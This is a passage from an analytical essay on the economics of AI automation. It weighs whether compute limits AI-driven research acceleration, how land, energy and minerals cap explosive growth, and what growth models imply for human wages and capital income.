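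People disagree about whether more research labor can substitute for compute, and both sides have plausible arguments. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully and try ideas on small models first, which saves compute. But they eventually have to test an idea in a large training run, and more thinking can't replace that test.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how well compute can replace labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate assumes that companies minimise costs, so how they respond to cheaper compute shows how well it can replace labour. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the four companies used far more of it per employee. Each 1% fall in the relative price went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, an elasticity well above one.

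The second version counts how many experiments at the scale of the company's latest models its research compute could run. Each operation became cheaper, but models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive. In this version, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is about zero, which means that adding more of one adds little without more of the other.

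| Data used | Elasticity if compute is the input | Elasticity if full-size experiments are the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with another measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

(A negative elasticity is impossible in the model. The main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

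Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in every check, but an elasticity of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, which makes compute a bottleneck in both versions. The first version has another weakness. Accounting for the size of training runs reversed its result, which should not have happened if compute alone were the right measure.

The second version rests on even weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of full-size experiments constant. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which suggests that a third was much too low, at least for that year. The error would affect the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

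Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so experiments could keep speeding up on the same chips. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, which take less compute to train as algorithms improve. If they need to test ideas on the latest models, the argument fails, because a company with a fixed number of chips would use the efficiency gain to make those models better, and a full-size experiment would take as much compute as before.

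The dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size test. This fixed advantage speeds up research but doesn't change whether it leads to runaway growth. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests, the number of useful experiments could keep growing without more chips.

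### Tasks and knowledge that AI lacks

Whitfill and Wu's model starts once AI can do everything a human researcher does. Tadepalli models the earlier period, when AI can do only some AI research tasks and the tasks are gross complements. Progress in this model comes from improving efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do, and capability, which is the share of tasks it can do. With a fixed number of chips and people, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

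If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research. Suppose people do a tenth of the tasks and the elasticity between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. Unlimited AI labour could then raise research at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute and the total AI workforce doesn't grow.

Research on efficiency and research on capability have separate returns, and both must exceed one for runaway growth. Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07 by averaging the first four rates in the table of efficiency gains, with half the weight on the first.

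The estimate of returns for capability relies on time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days. Judging by how work is split between short and long tasks in METR's set, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

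When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges meant to span the published evidence, both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of runaway growth. The model leaves out experiment compute, which could make a runaway harder. It also counts AI with better judgement than the best human researchers only as an efficiency gain, which could make a runaway look harder than it is. A more reliable finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. Growth ran away in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

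The capability figure has more room for error, but it also depends heavily on assumptions. Only 15 of the tasks used to fit the distribution have a measured length above four hours. Fitting the distribution to all tasks above one hour lowers the returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Assuming that tasks cannot replace one another at all (an elasticity of zero) has about the same effect. With both changes, the returns fall to about 0.5.

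Research may also need information that only the wider economy can provide. A million virtual chemists would still have to wait for patients in a drug trial to respond. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI has advanced quickly because developers learned to use the internet's huge stock of data, and that further advances may require records of what people learn at work. If so, useful research would eventually grow only as fast as output, however many AI researchers there were. High returns in software would not be enough for runaway growth, because the returns for technology as a whole would also have to exceed one.

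This objection is weaker in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many results without waiting for events in the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could speed up AI research while the economy changed much less.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

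The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much.

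Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the problem of low-value work that people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic tried to exclude such work by asking about projects that staff would have pursued anyway, but it still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than reported.

AI has improved most at tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program. In May 2025 its model averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 a newer one reached a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

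Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path and asked its models for a better next step. The best model from November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, the test shows improvement between models but doesn't show that AI has better judgement than people. Anthropic still finds large gaps in its models' ability to choose goals.

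OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, though available compute had also grown. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, and compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

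Cunningham and colleagues relate such figures to runaway progress using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If returns to research are 1, progress keeps accelerating only if those points also double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is only 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have taken a gain of about ninefold.

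Even 9% is generous, because research also needs compute. Salaries are roughly a third of the cost of developing models. If the same share applies to research, and research effort is a Cobb-Douglas function of labor and compute, then making every researcher four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But these are averages over more than a year, and the gain from each point is probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

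### What would change the conclusion

On present estimates, automating research alone would not make growth run away across the whole economy. Bloom's estimate of one third would have to triple to reach the threshold of one, and Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of three fifths would have to rise by two thirds. The gap is smaller if machines and people are easier to substitute in production. Under a Cobb-Douglas function in which machines earn a third of income, the threshold falls to two thirds, just above Ekerdt and Wu's estimate. With the same function and their estimate, growth would run away once machines did more than 40% of production tasks.

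For software, small changes in the estimates could reverse the answer. Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07 would fall below one if efficiency grew about 7% more slowly than estimated. Counting experiments as research effort lowers the returns to 0.8, and software efficiency would then have to improve 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold to bring them back to one. Both rates are well within the range of published estimates. But if labour and experiments are gross complements, faster efficiency gains would not produce runaway growth. That would require the elasticity of substitution between them to be at least one, and if it were exactly one, the returns would still have to exceed 3.

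The conclusion from company data also depends on how fast efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples each year. If it rises tenfold instead, returns to research are 2.1 and the required gain per capability point falls from 15% to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold estimate, at 9% per point, would then be enough. The more cautious figure of 3% would be enough only if returns were above 5.

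AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024, which would let outsiders estimate efficiency gains directly. They could also give randomly chosen research teams extra staff or extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers achieved almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of compute would be less of a worry, at least at first.

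## Land, energy and raw materials as limits

The machines that do research need land, power and metal, however high the returns to research are. Investment cannot increase the Earth's land area, so land is a fixed factor. Its effect on growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace it.

If the fixed factor is a gross complement to everything else, output has a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek take this case from *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018). As machines multiply, the fixed factor becomes the scarce input, and its owners end up with nearly all income, leaving little for workers or the owners of machines. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, the fixed factor keeps a constant share of income and slows growth without stopping it.

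In the table, land stands for all natural resources and starts with 5% of income.

| Machines and workers | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Land's share | Output, elasticity 1 | Land's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10% | 1.9 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 8.9 | 5% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 79 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 708 | 5% |
| Limit | 20 | 100% | no limit | 5% |

After the first doubling of machines and workers, output in the two economies differs by only about 1%. Land's share has by then nearly doubled in one and stayed the same in the other, so it distinguishes them much sooner than output does. Near the ceiling, output can grow only as fast as inventors find ways to get more out of the same land.

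### Growth with a constant resource share

Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson in concentrating on the case where the share is constant. If v is the fixed factor's share of income, W its quantity, and F the combined input of machines and workers, then

Y = A F^(1−v) W^v

In the long run F grows as fast as output, while W doesn't grow at all. The growth rate of output, g, is therefore the growth rate of A plus (1 − v)g, which gives

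g = growth rate of A / v

This is the Solow formula with land in place of labour. Suppose productivity grows by 1% a year. Before automation, labour and land are both fixed. If capital earns 33% of income, labour and land earn the other 67%, and output grows by 1.5% a year. Once machines can do all the work, only land is fixed. If land earns 5% of income, output can grow by 20% a year, about 13 times as fast as before automation. With a land share of 10%, output could grow by 10% a year, and with a share of 20%, by only 5%.

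An economy could take generations to reach 20% growth. In the first example of saving-driven growth, 10% of machines wear out each year and the stock of machines grows by 10% a year. If land then receives 5% of income and productivity grows by 1% a year, the growth rate of machines takes about 60 years to rise from 10% to 15%.

An economy that starts above 20% slows down just as gradually. If the stock of machines starts out growing by 60% a year, and machines wear out at the same rate as before, the stock is still growing by 49% a year after ten years and 42% after twenty. By then there are about 20,000 times as many machines. A constant 5% share therefore does little to slow growth, and an expansion this large would probably run into physical limits that the formula leaves out.

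### Why a small share need not stay small

Trammell and Korinek note that the resource share, now below 5% of income, is not rising appreciably. They infer that a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. But the ceiling on output also depends on the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else. If resources start with 5% of income, the ceiling is 160,000 times the starting level of output at an elasticity of 0.8, 20 times at 0.5, and only 2.7 times at 0.25.

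The flat resource share is somewhat reassuring, since capital grew enormously over the same period while the Earth's stock of natural resources was fixed, but it is weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year or two. The share held steady at ordinary growth rates, when companies had time to find new deposits and learn to get more output from each ton of fuel or metal. If such progress raises the effective supply of resources by 2% a year, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, then 3% annual growth in machines and workers together raises the resource share from 5% to 8% of income in fifty years, which would be easy to miss. At 60% annual growth, the share reaches a third of income in five years.

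Hanson's 2001 model uses more conservative assumptions. Its exponents assign 23% of income to inputs that nobody can build, so growth falls back to 4.3% a year once computers stop getting cheaper.

### Sunlight and waste heat

Energy is the easiest resource to measure. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, which leaves room for about 12 doublings of energy use. Erdil and Besiroglu put the sunlight at 4.4 × 10^16 watts and human use at 4 × 10^13 watts, a ratio of 1,100, which still leaves room for about 10 doublings.

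Nobody could use all of that sunlight, since it also falls on oceans, forests and farms. Solar panels that convert 20% of it into electricity and cover a tenth of the Earth's habitable land would supply about 20 times present energy use, or a little over four doublings. (The practical margin is somewhat larger, because a unit of electricity can replace more than one unit of fuel, and because deserts do not count as habitable.)

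Heat limits how much energy nuclear power, fusion and fossil fuels can supply. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and these three sources release heat that the surface would not otherwise have received. Solar panels add little heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. If the three sources grew to supply 50 times today's total energy use, the extra heat would equal about 1% of sunlight. By a simple radiation calculation, that would warm the surface by roughly 0.7°C, before feedbacks such as additional water vapour in the air. At 500 times today's use, the warming would be about 7°C.

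The table gives the number of years until energy use reaches three of these levels.

| Yearly growth of energy use | 20-fold (panels on a tenth of habitable land) | 50-fold (waste heat at 1% of sunlight) | 5,000-fold (all sunlight at the surface) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 151 | 198 | 430 |
| 5% | 61 | 80 | 175 |
| 10% | 31 | 41 | 89 |
| 30% | 11 | 15 | 32 |
| 100% | 4 | 6 | 12 |

If output grows 30% a year, it will reach all of these limits within a working lifetime, whereas at 2% a year it would take many generations. Using energy more efficiently would postpone the limits, because output could then grow faster than energy use.

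Moving industry into space would postpone these limits much further. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts, enough for energy use to double another 31 times. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the speed of light would still limit how fast an economy could reach new territory, however much it invested.

### Electricity for data centres

Current power shortages have little to do with any of these limits. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Total electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

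The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects 1.2% for AI alone but says the share could easily exceed 2%. Even 950 terawatt-hours a year is about one part in 400,000 of the sunlight in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate.

Data centres are limited by a shortage of equipment to generate and deliver electricity. A new gas turbine takes five years to arrive and a transformer two to three, according to the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*, and manufacturers are wary of building many new factories. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) also lists grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks. Some developers plan to generate power on site, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts proposed were under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. Data centres'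 additional demand by then averages 53 gigawatts, and on-site plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, so most of the new supply has to come through the grid.

These delays could slow the growth of compute well before 2030. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% a year. Epoch AI projects that the total capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year. For both projections to hold, the computing done per unit of electricity would have to rise about 85% a year. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but much of that gain comes from better software. It also finds that agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Epoch AI considers power a credible cause of a slowdown, though it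 sees no compelling reason for current trends to end before 2030.

Share prices fit the view that equipment is scarcer than energy. The IEA found no general rise in the value of energy companies since the release of ChatGPT, while shares in turbine and electrical equipment makers have become more closely tied to AI. If investors expected AI to make energy itself scarce for a long time, the owners of fuel and power stations should have gained too.

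The Hormuz crisis of 2026 caused a much larger shortage, and the IEA calls it the largest energy shock in history. Yet this shock also left the IEA's main long-term scenarios nearly unchanged from the previous year's, as Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*. Many countries responded by electrifying faster and relying more on domestic energy. These scenarios are projections, so they are evidence only of what energy analysts expect.

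A temporary shortage can still become permanent if the economy grows fast enough. If the economy doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large by the time a turbine ordered five years earlier arrives. Manufacturers would have to expand far ahead of demand, which they are reluctant to do even now. As in Binder's delay equation, these delays slow growth but do not cap output.

### Minerals and land

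The IEA warns that an accident or a political dispute could interrupt the supply of critical minerals that data centres need, because a few countries refine most of them. Trade restrictions have already affected minerals used in advanced power electronics. However, other countries can build refineries, so a shortage would last only until those were running.

Trammell and Korinek point out that rare earths occur throughout the crust, so over the long run a shortage of minerals becomes a need for more energy to extract them. Producing a ton of metal takes 100 tons of rock if the ore is 1% metal and 10,000 tons if it is 0.01%. If an economy spends 1% of its energy on mining and the best remaining ore becomes ten times poorer, mining the same quantity of metal takes roughly 10% of the economy's energy. In Binder's calculations, costlier mining and energy slowed growth only modestly.

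Recycling would help a rapidly growing economy very little. Suppose machines last ten years and production doubles every year. The machines that wear out this year were built when production was about a thousandth of its present level, so their scrap can supply only about 0.1% of the metal for new ones. If growth stopped, scrap could eventually supply nearly all the metal needed. Minerals therefore limit an economy's growth rate more than its eventual size.

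Land leaves less room for growth than sunlight does. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They round the possible expansion to two orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 67, or six doublings. If the built-up area grew 5% a year, it would cover all habitable land in 86 years; at 30% a year, it would take 16. Much of the remaining land grows food or shelters wildlife, so society might stop well short of using it all. But taller buildings, factories that run all night and sites in deserts or at sea would let output grow faster than the built-up area.

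The land shortages that developers face today are local. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. Several jurisdictions have temporarily banned new data centres while grid operators work through a backlog of applications. Developers can build elsewhere if power lines and permits are available, so this limit depends more on governments than on geography.

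### How soon the limits bind

Erdil and Besiroglu offer a historical argument for expecting an early limit. Since the agricultural era, economic growth has sped up about 30-fold, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing with output. Applied to this history, a standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again, though a single case is weak evidence. After looking at land, energy and capital individually, Erdil and Besiroglu lower the figure substantially and call it unlikely that such inputs will prevent explosive growth.

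At the other extreme, Forethought calculates that the number of robots would be doubling in less than a day before the Earth ran out of room for them. This is hard to reconcile with the energy figures. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, the doubling time falls below a day after about 25 doublings, when there would be nearly 50 million times as many robots. That is conceivable for robots, which are now a tiny part of the economy. But if energy use had to grow in proportion from its present level, it would use up all the sunlight after 12 doublings, when the doubling time was still about three weeks. Forethought describes its calculation as quick and sets other resource limits aside.

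How much an early limit matters also depends on what makes growth fast. If growth starts at 2% a year and accelerates so that output becomes infinite after a century, growth passes 30% only once the economy is 225 times its original size. A firm limit at 67-fold, the figure for land, would stop the acceleration at about 16%, while a limit at 5,000-fold would come long after growth had become explosive. If machines can already double every year, growth is explosive from the start, and even the 67-fold limit would allow six years of it. Early limits are therefore less of a concern if growth comes from self-reproducing industry than if research gradually speeds it up from today's rate.

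Recent electricity data suggest that limits would arrive late, but only at ordinary rates of growth. Comparing US states, European countries and parts of Asia between 2019 and 2024, Kauf finds that higher demand did not necessarily raise the price per unit. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would add only 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035, and that known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption. The estimate of added demand is low because the IEA expects the growth to come mainly from office work and services in rich countries, which use little energy per dollar. An industrial expansion like Binder's would use far more energy, because the power stations and steelworks would have to double along with everything else.

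## What the models imply for human wages

In nearly every model with buildable workers, the labour share shrinks towards zero. This alone does not determine what happens to wages, because

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If the labour share falls from 60% to 6% while output per worker rises 100-fold, wages rise tenfold. If output per worker rises only fivefold, wages halve. The fall in the US labour share since 2000 took about 0.7 percentage points a year off wage growth. With productivity growing at its long-run average of 2.2% a year, wages could still rise 1.5% a year.

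### Robots that take workers' equipment

In Samuelson's example, a robot that perfectly substitutes for one worker reduces the number of workers but leaves their wage at subsistence. Samuelson used it to argue against the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who had believed that a viable invention could not reduce total output in an efficient economy.

In a chapter for *Dynamism*, a 2020 book by Edmund Phelps and co-authors, Hoon puts the same robot into an economy with a fixed population. Owners can instantly refit any machine as an "additive" robot, one that adds to the workforce. Suppose that 100 people work with 400 machines in a Cobb-Douglas economy where α is one third. A machine earns 0.13 a year and a worker earns 1.06, so owners turn machines into robots until both earn the same, which happens at 233 robots. The 333 workers, human and robotic, now share 167 machines, or half a machine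 each instead of four. Output rises by two thirds, but the wage halves to 0.53. It never recovers, because owners divide all later investment between robots and machines in the proportion that keeps half a machine per worker.

Hoon also considers "multiplicative" robots, which make each person more productive, as a lifting device does for an older worker. The wage may fall when these robots are introduced, but it then grows indefinitely, and workers keep a constant share of income. Other chapters of the book describe two more ways for wages to recover. Factory buildings, which can't be converted into robots, become more profitable and attract investment. Cheaper capital goods also draw some workers into innovation.

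Trammell and Korinek give a formula for the loss. With θ again standing for the number of people that one unit of capital can replace,

growth of wages = growth of A − α × growth of θ

In the earlier example of a $1 million robot, a tenfold drop in the robot's cost would lower the wage from $120,000 to $54,000. General productivity would have to more than double to make up the loss. Cheaper robots lower wages here because they draw capital away from equipment for human workers.

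Wages fall even faster in Hanson's 2001 model, where they fall with the user cost of computers. If computer prices halve every two years, a wage of $41,000 shrinks to about $7,200 in five years and $1,300 in ten. Hanson notes that wages might fall below human subsistence if machines cost less than that to keep running. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, the same fall in robot prices would lower wages by only about 12% a year, before counting any general technological progress. The return on capital rises in their version, so the cost of renting a robot falls more slowly than the price of buying one. Hanson holds the interest rate constant, and the gains in his model go to the owners of inputs that nobody can build.

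This comparison suggests that if production has constant returns and the return on capital is no higher than before, better technology cannot lower the average wage, because the extra income must go to workers. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) quotes a more optimistic finding by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning. Under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. This finding is a good guide to past technology but a weaker one to machines that can reproduce themselves, because such machines could keep the return on capital high permanently.

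### A ceiling at the cost of replacement

Restrepo expects wages to level off. The table shows this for the house economy, where replacing a person takes 1 unit of compute in design and 9 in construction.

| Compute | Houses | Wage, in houses | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 110 | 20 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 910 | 100 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 9,910 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9% |

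Once computers do both jobs, a builder saves 9 units of compute, each of which could produce a tenth of a house, so the builder is worth 0.9 houses a year however many houses the economy makes. People value the singer's work at 3 houses, so the singer earns less than the ceiling of 5 houses for singing. Above that ceiling, a computer would replace the singer.

The level of the ceiling depends on how much harder one job is for computers than the other. If better software halved the compute needed for both jobs, each builder would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the wage would stay at 0.9. If software improved only at construction until both jobs took 1 unit, the wage would fall back to 0.5. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once capital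 has caught up, while immigrants with different skills raise existing workers' total earnings.

Restrepo proves that total wages cannot end up below their level before AI. In the proof, a small group of workers moves into a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If their wages outside the zone were less than the value of that output, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so it does not cover Hoon's economy, where workers in such a zone would need machines whose owners now expect four times the old return.

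Wages may also drop on the way to the ceiling. In the earlier case where nobody can automate construction until compute reaches 910, designs become so plentiful that they are worth nothing, and each builder earns one house. When someone finds a way to automate construction, the wage drops from 1 house to 0.9, even though output jumps.

The ceiling on wages stays constant only if technology does not improve. When some compute does research, technology improves, so each unit of compute and each person produces more. In the earlier case, where compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, technology improves by 10% a year. Wages would also grow by 10% a year, while output would grow by 40%.

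### Wages that rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024), wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Production consists of many tasks that are gross complements. People can do all of them, and machines can do a growing share. Automation first helps workers, because they can concentrate on fewer tasks while plentiful machines do the rest. Eventually so few tasks are left that workers crowd into them, and some return to tasks that machines can also do. From then on, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

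The table uses their production function, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. The first row and first column describe the economy at the start of their simulations, when workers receive about two thirds of income.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with initial capital | Wage with twice the capital | Wage with ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.05 | 2.94 |
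| 80% | 0.62 | 1.67 | 6.88 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 6.56 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages in the simulation grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three, and output then grows by 18% a year. More capital raises the peak in wages and postpones the collapse, but it makes no difference to wages once all tasks are automated.

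The speed of automation can matter more than its extent. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise forever at about 2% a year. Wages rise fastest, by 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over more than 18% of them each year, capital cannot build up fast enough and wages collapse. When a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do, wages collapse but start growing again around year nine, after enough capital has built up.

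The early rise in wages is much more certain than the depth of the later collapse. Trammell and Korinek consider the rise robust, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would still raise average wages in the United States today. But Trammell and Korinek, one of whom built the model, point out that past data fit many versions of it equally well, and that these versions imply different wages after full automation. The figure of 0.50 also depends on assuming that one unit of capital equals one worker at every automated task, so people have no relative strengths left, unlike the builders in the house economy.

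Average wages can also hide large differences between workers. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they would have. Korinek and Suh find that if workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of the most capable could earn ever more, while everyone else is paid only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

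### Abundant machines and scarce people

Wages can rise even after machines become able to do everything, provided that machines and people are gross but imperfect substitutes. Each new machine then makes human labour slightly more valuable, and these gains add up as the number of machines grows. In the opening section's example with an elasticity of 2, a 100-fold increase in machines raised output 30-fold and cut the labour share from 50% to 9%, so wages rose 5.5-fold.

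The next table extends this example. Its last two columns add land, which receives a constant share of income.

| Elasticity between machines and people | Change in wages, no land | Land earns 5% of income | Land earns 20% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 5 | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold | no change |
| 10 | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | falls by 32% |
| Perfect substitutes | no change | falls by 18% | falls by 54% |

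Wage gains can disappear if machines keep getting better at people's tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation*, where production generates the data that machines learn from, wages stagnate if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at or below 1/η (2 when η is 0.5). Hard-to-replace tasks don't protect workers in this model as they normally would, because the economy responds to their scarcity by producing more of them, which also generates the data machines lacked to learn them.

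Customers may want a person to provide some services even when machines could do so. In Hanson's variation with jobs reserved for people, wages grow by almost 30% a year, nearly as fast as output, because people's share of income stops falling. Trammell and Korinek suggest childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as possible examples of such work, and observe that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero since engines outperformed them.

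Restrepo's ceiling seems to contradict this, since it applies to human services too. The disagreement is about whether enough computing can make up for the absence of a person. Restrepo thinks few people would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman team of experts were always available. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a wedding or a football match. Korinek and Suh add that people might stop reserving jobs such as judging for humans if machines became demonstrably fairer. For wages to keep up with output, buyers would have to keep spending a steady share of their rapidly growing income on human company, and it is doubtful that a few occupations could attract that much spending.

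### How land turns gains into losses

A fixed supply of land pushes wages down as machines are added, because each worker, human or digital, has less land to work with. If land receives a share v of income, more machines raise wages only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1/v. At a share of 5%, this threshold is 20, so wages can rise even if machines are very close substitutes for people. At a share of 20%, the threshold is 5.

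Limited land would lower wages only slowly at today's resource share. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and land earns 5% of income, the combined input of machines and workers would have to grow about a millionfold to halve the wage. If that input doubled every year, productivity growth of about 3.5% a year would keep wages steady. Wages would fall much faster if land were a gross complement to everything else, because land's share of income would then rise.

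Korinek and Suh show that a fixed factor can end wage growth even if its share of income stays constant. In one of their scenarios, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and wages rise forever. When they add a fixed factor that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital, because the fixed factor discourages the investment that had kept workers scarce.

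Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Before the Industrial Revolution, scarce land pushed wages down to subsistence, but they didn't stay below it for long because hungry populations shrank. Machines that cost less to maintain than people would remove this floor. Demand for land to support the machines could also raise its price until a person's wage no longer bought enough food. Barnett adds that comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that people have useful work to do but not that the work pays enough to live on.

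The long-run argument is strong if technology eventually stops improving, as Barnett expects. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The 20-year figure is harder to support because it relies partly on railways and factories growing much more slowly than the number of AI workers. Binder's calculations suggest that ordinary industry could double about every year if robots did the work.

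### Income from owning machines

A fall in wages makes people poorer only if they have no other income. If the ten people in the house economy share 910 units of compute equally, each receives 0.9 houses in wages and 9.1 from compute. Someone who owns no compute receives only the 0.9 in wages, and someone with a tenth of an equal share receives about 1.8 in total.

The same holds in Hanson's model, where the economy grows 90-fold in ten years. An example is someone who earns $41,000 in wages and $1,000 from capital, and who keeps a constant share of the economy's capital.

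| Year | Wage | Income from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $41,000 | $1,000 | $42,000 |
| 5 | $7,200 | $9,500 | $16,700 |
| 10 | $1,300 | $90,000 | $91,300 |

Total income first falls by 60%, then rises to more than double its starting level within ten years. To keep a constant share, this person has to keep reinvesting as much of their capital income as other owners do, just when they most need the money. Many people would have to sell capital instead, which would not be possible for those who started without any.

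*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post on the blog of the company Mechanize, argues that full automation would probably make most people much better off even if wages collapsed, because they would also have income from investments and other sources. The models support the claim that this income would exist, but they do not show who would receive it, since that depends on who owns the machines and what governments do. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns, as some countries do with oil.

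### Telling the cases apart

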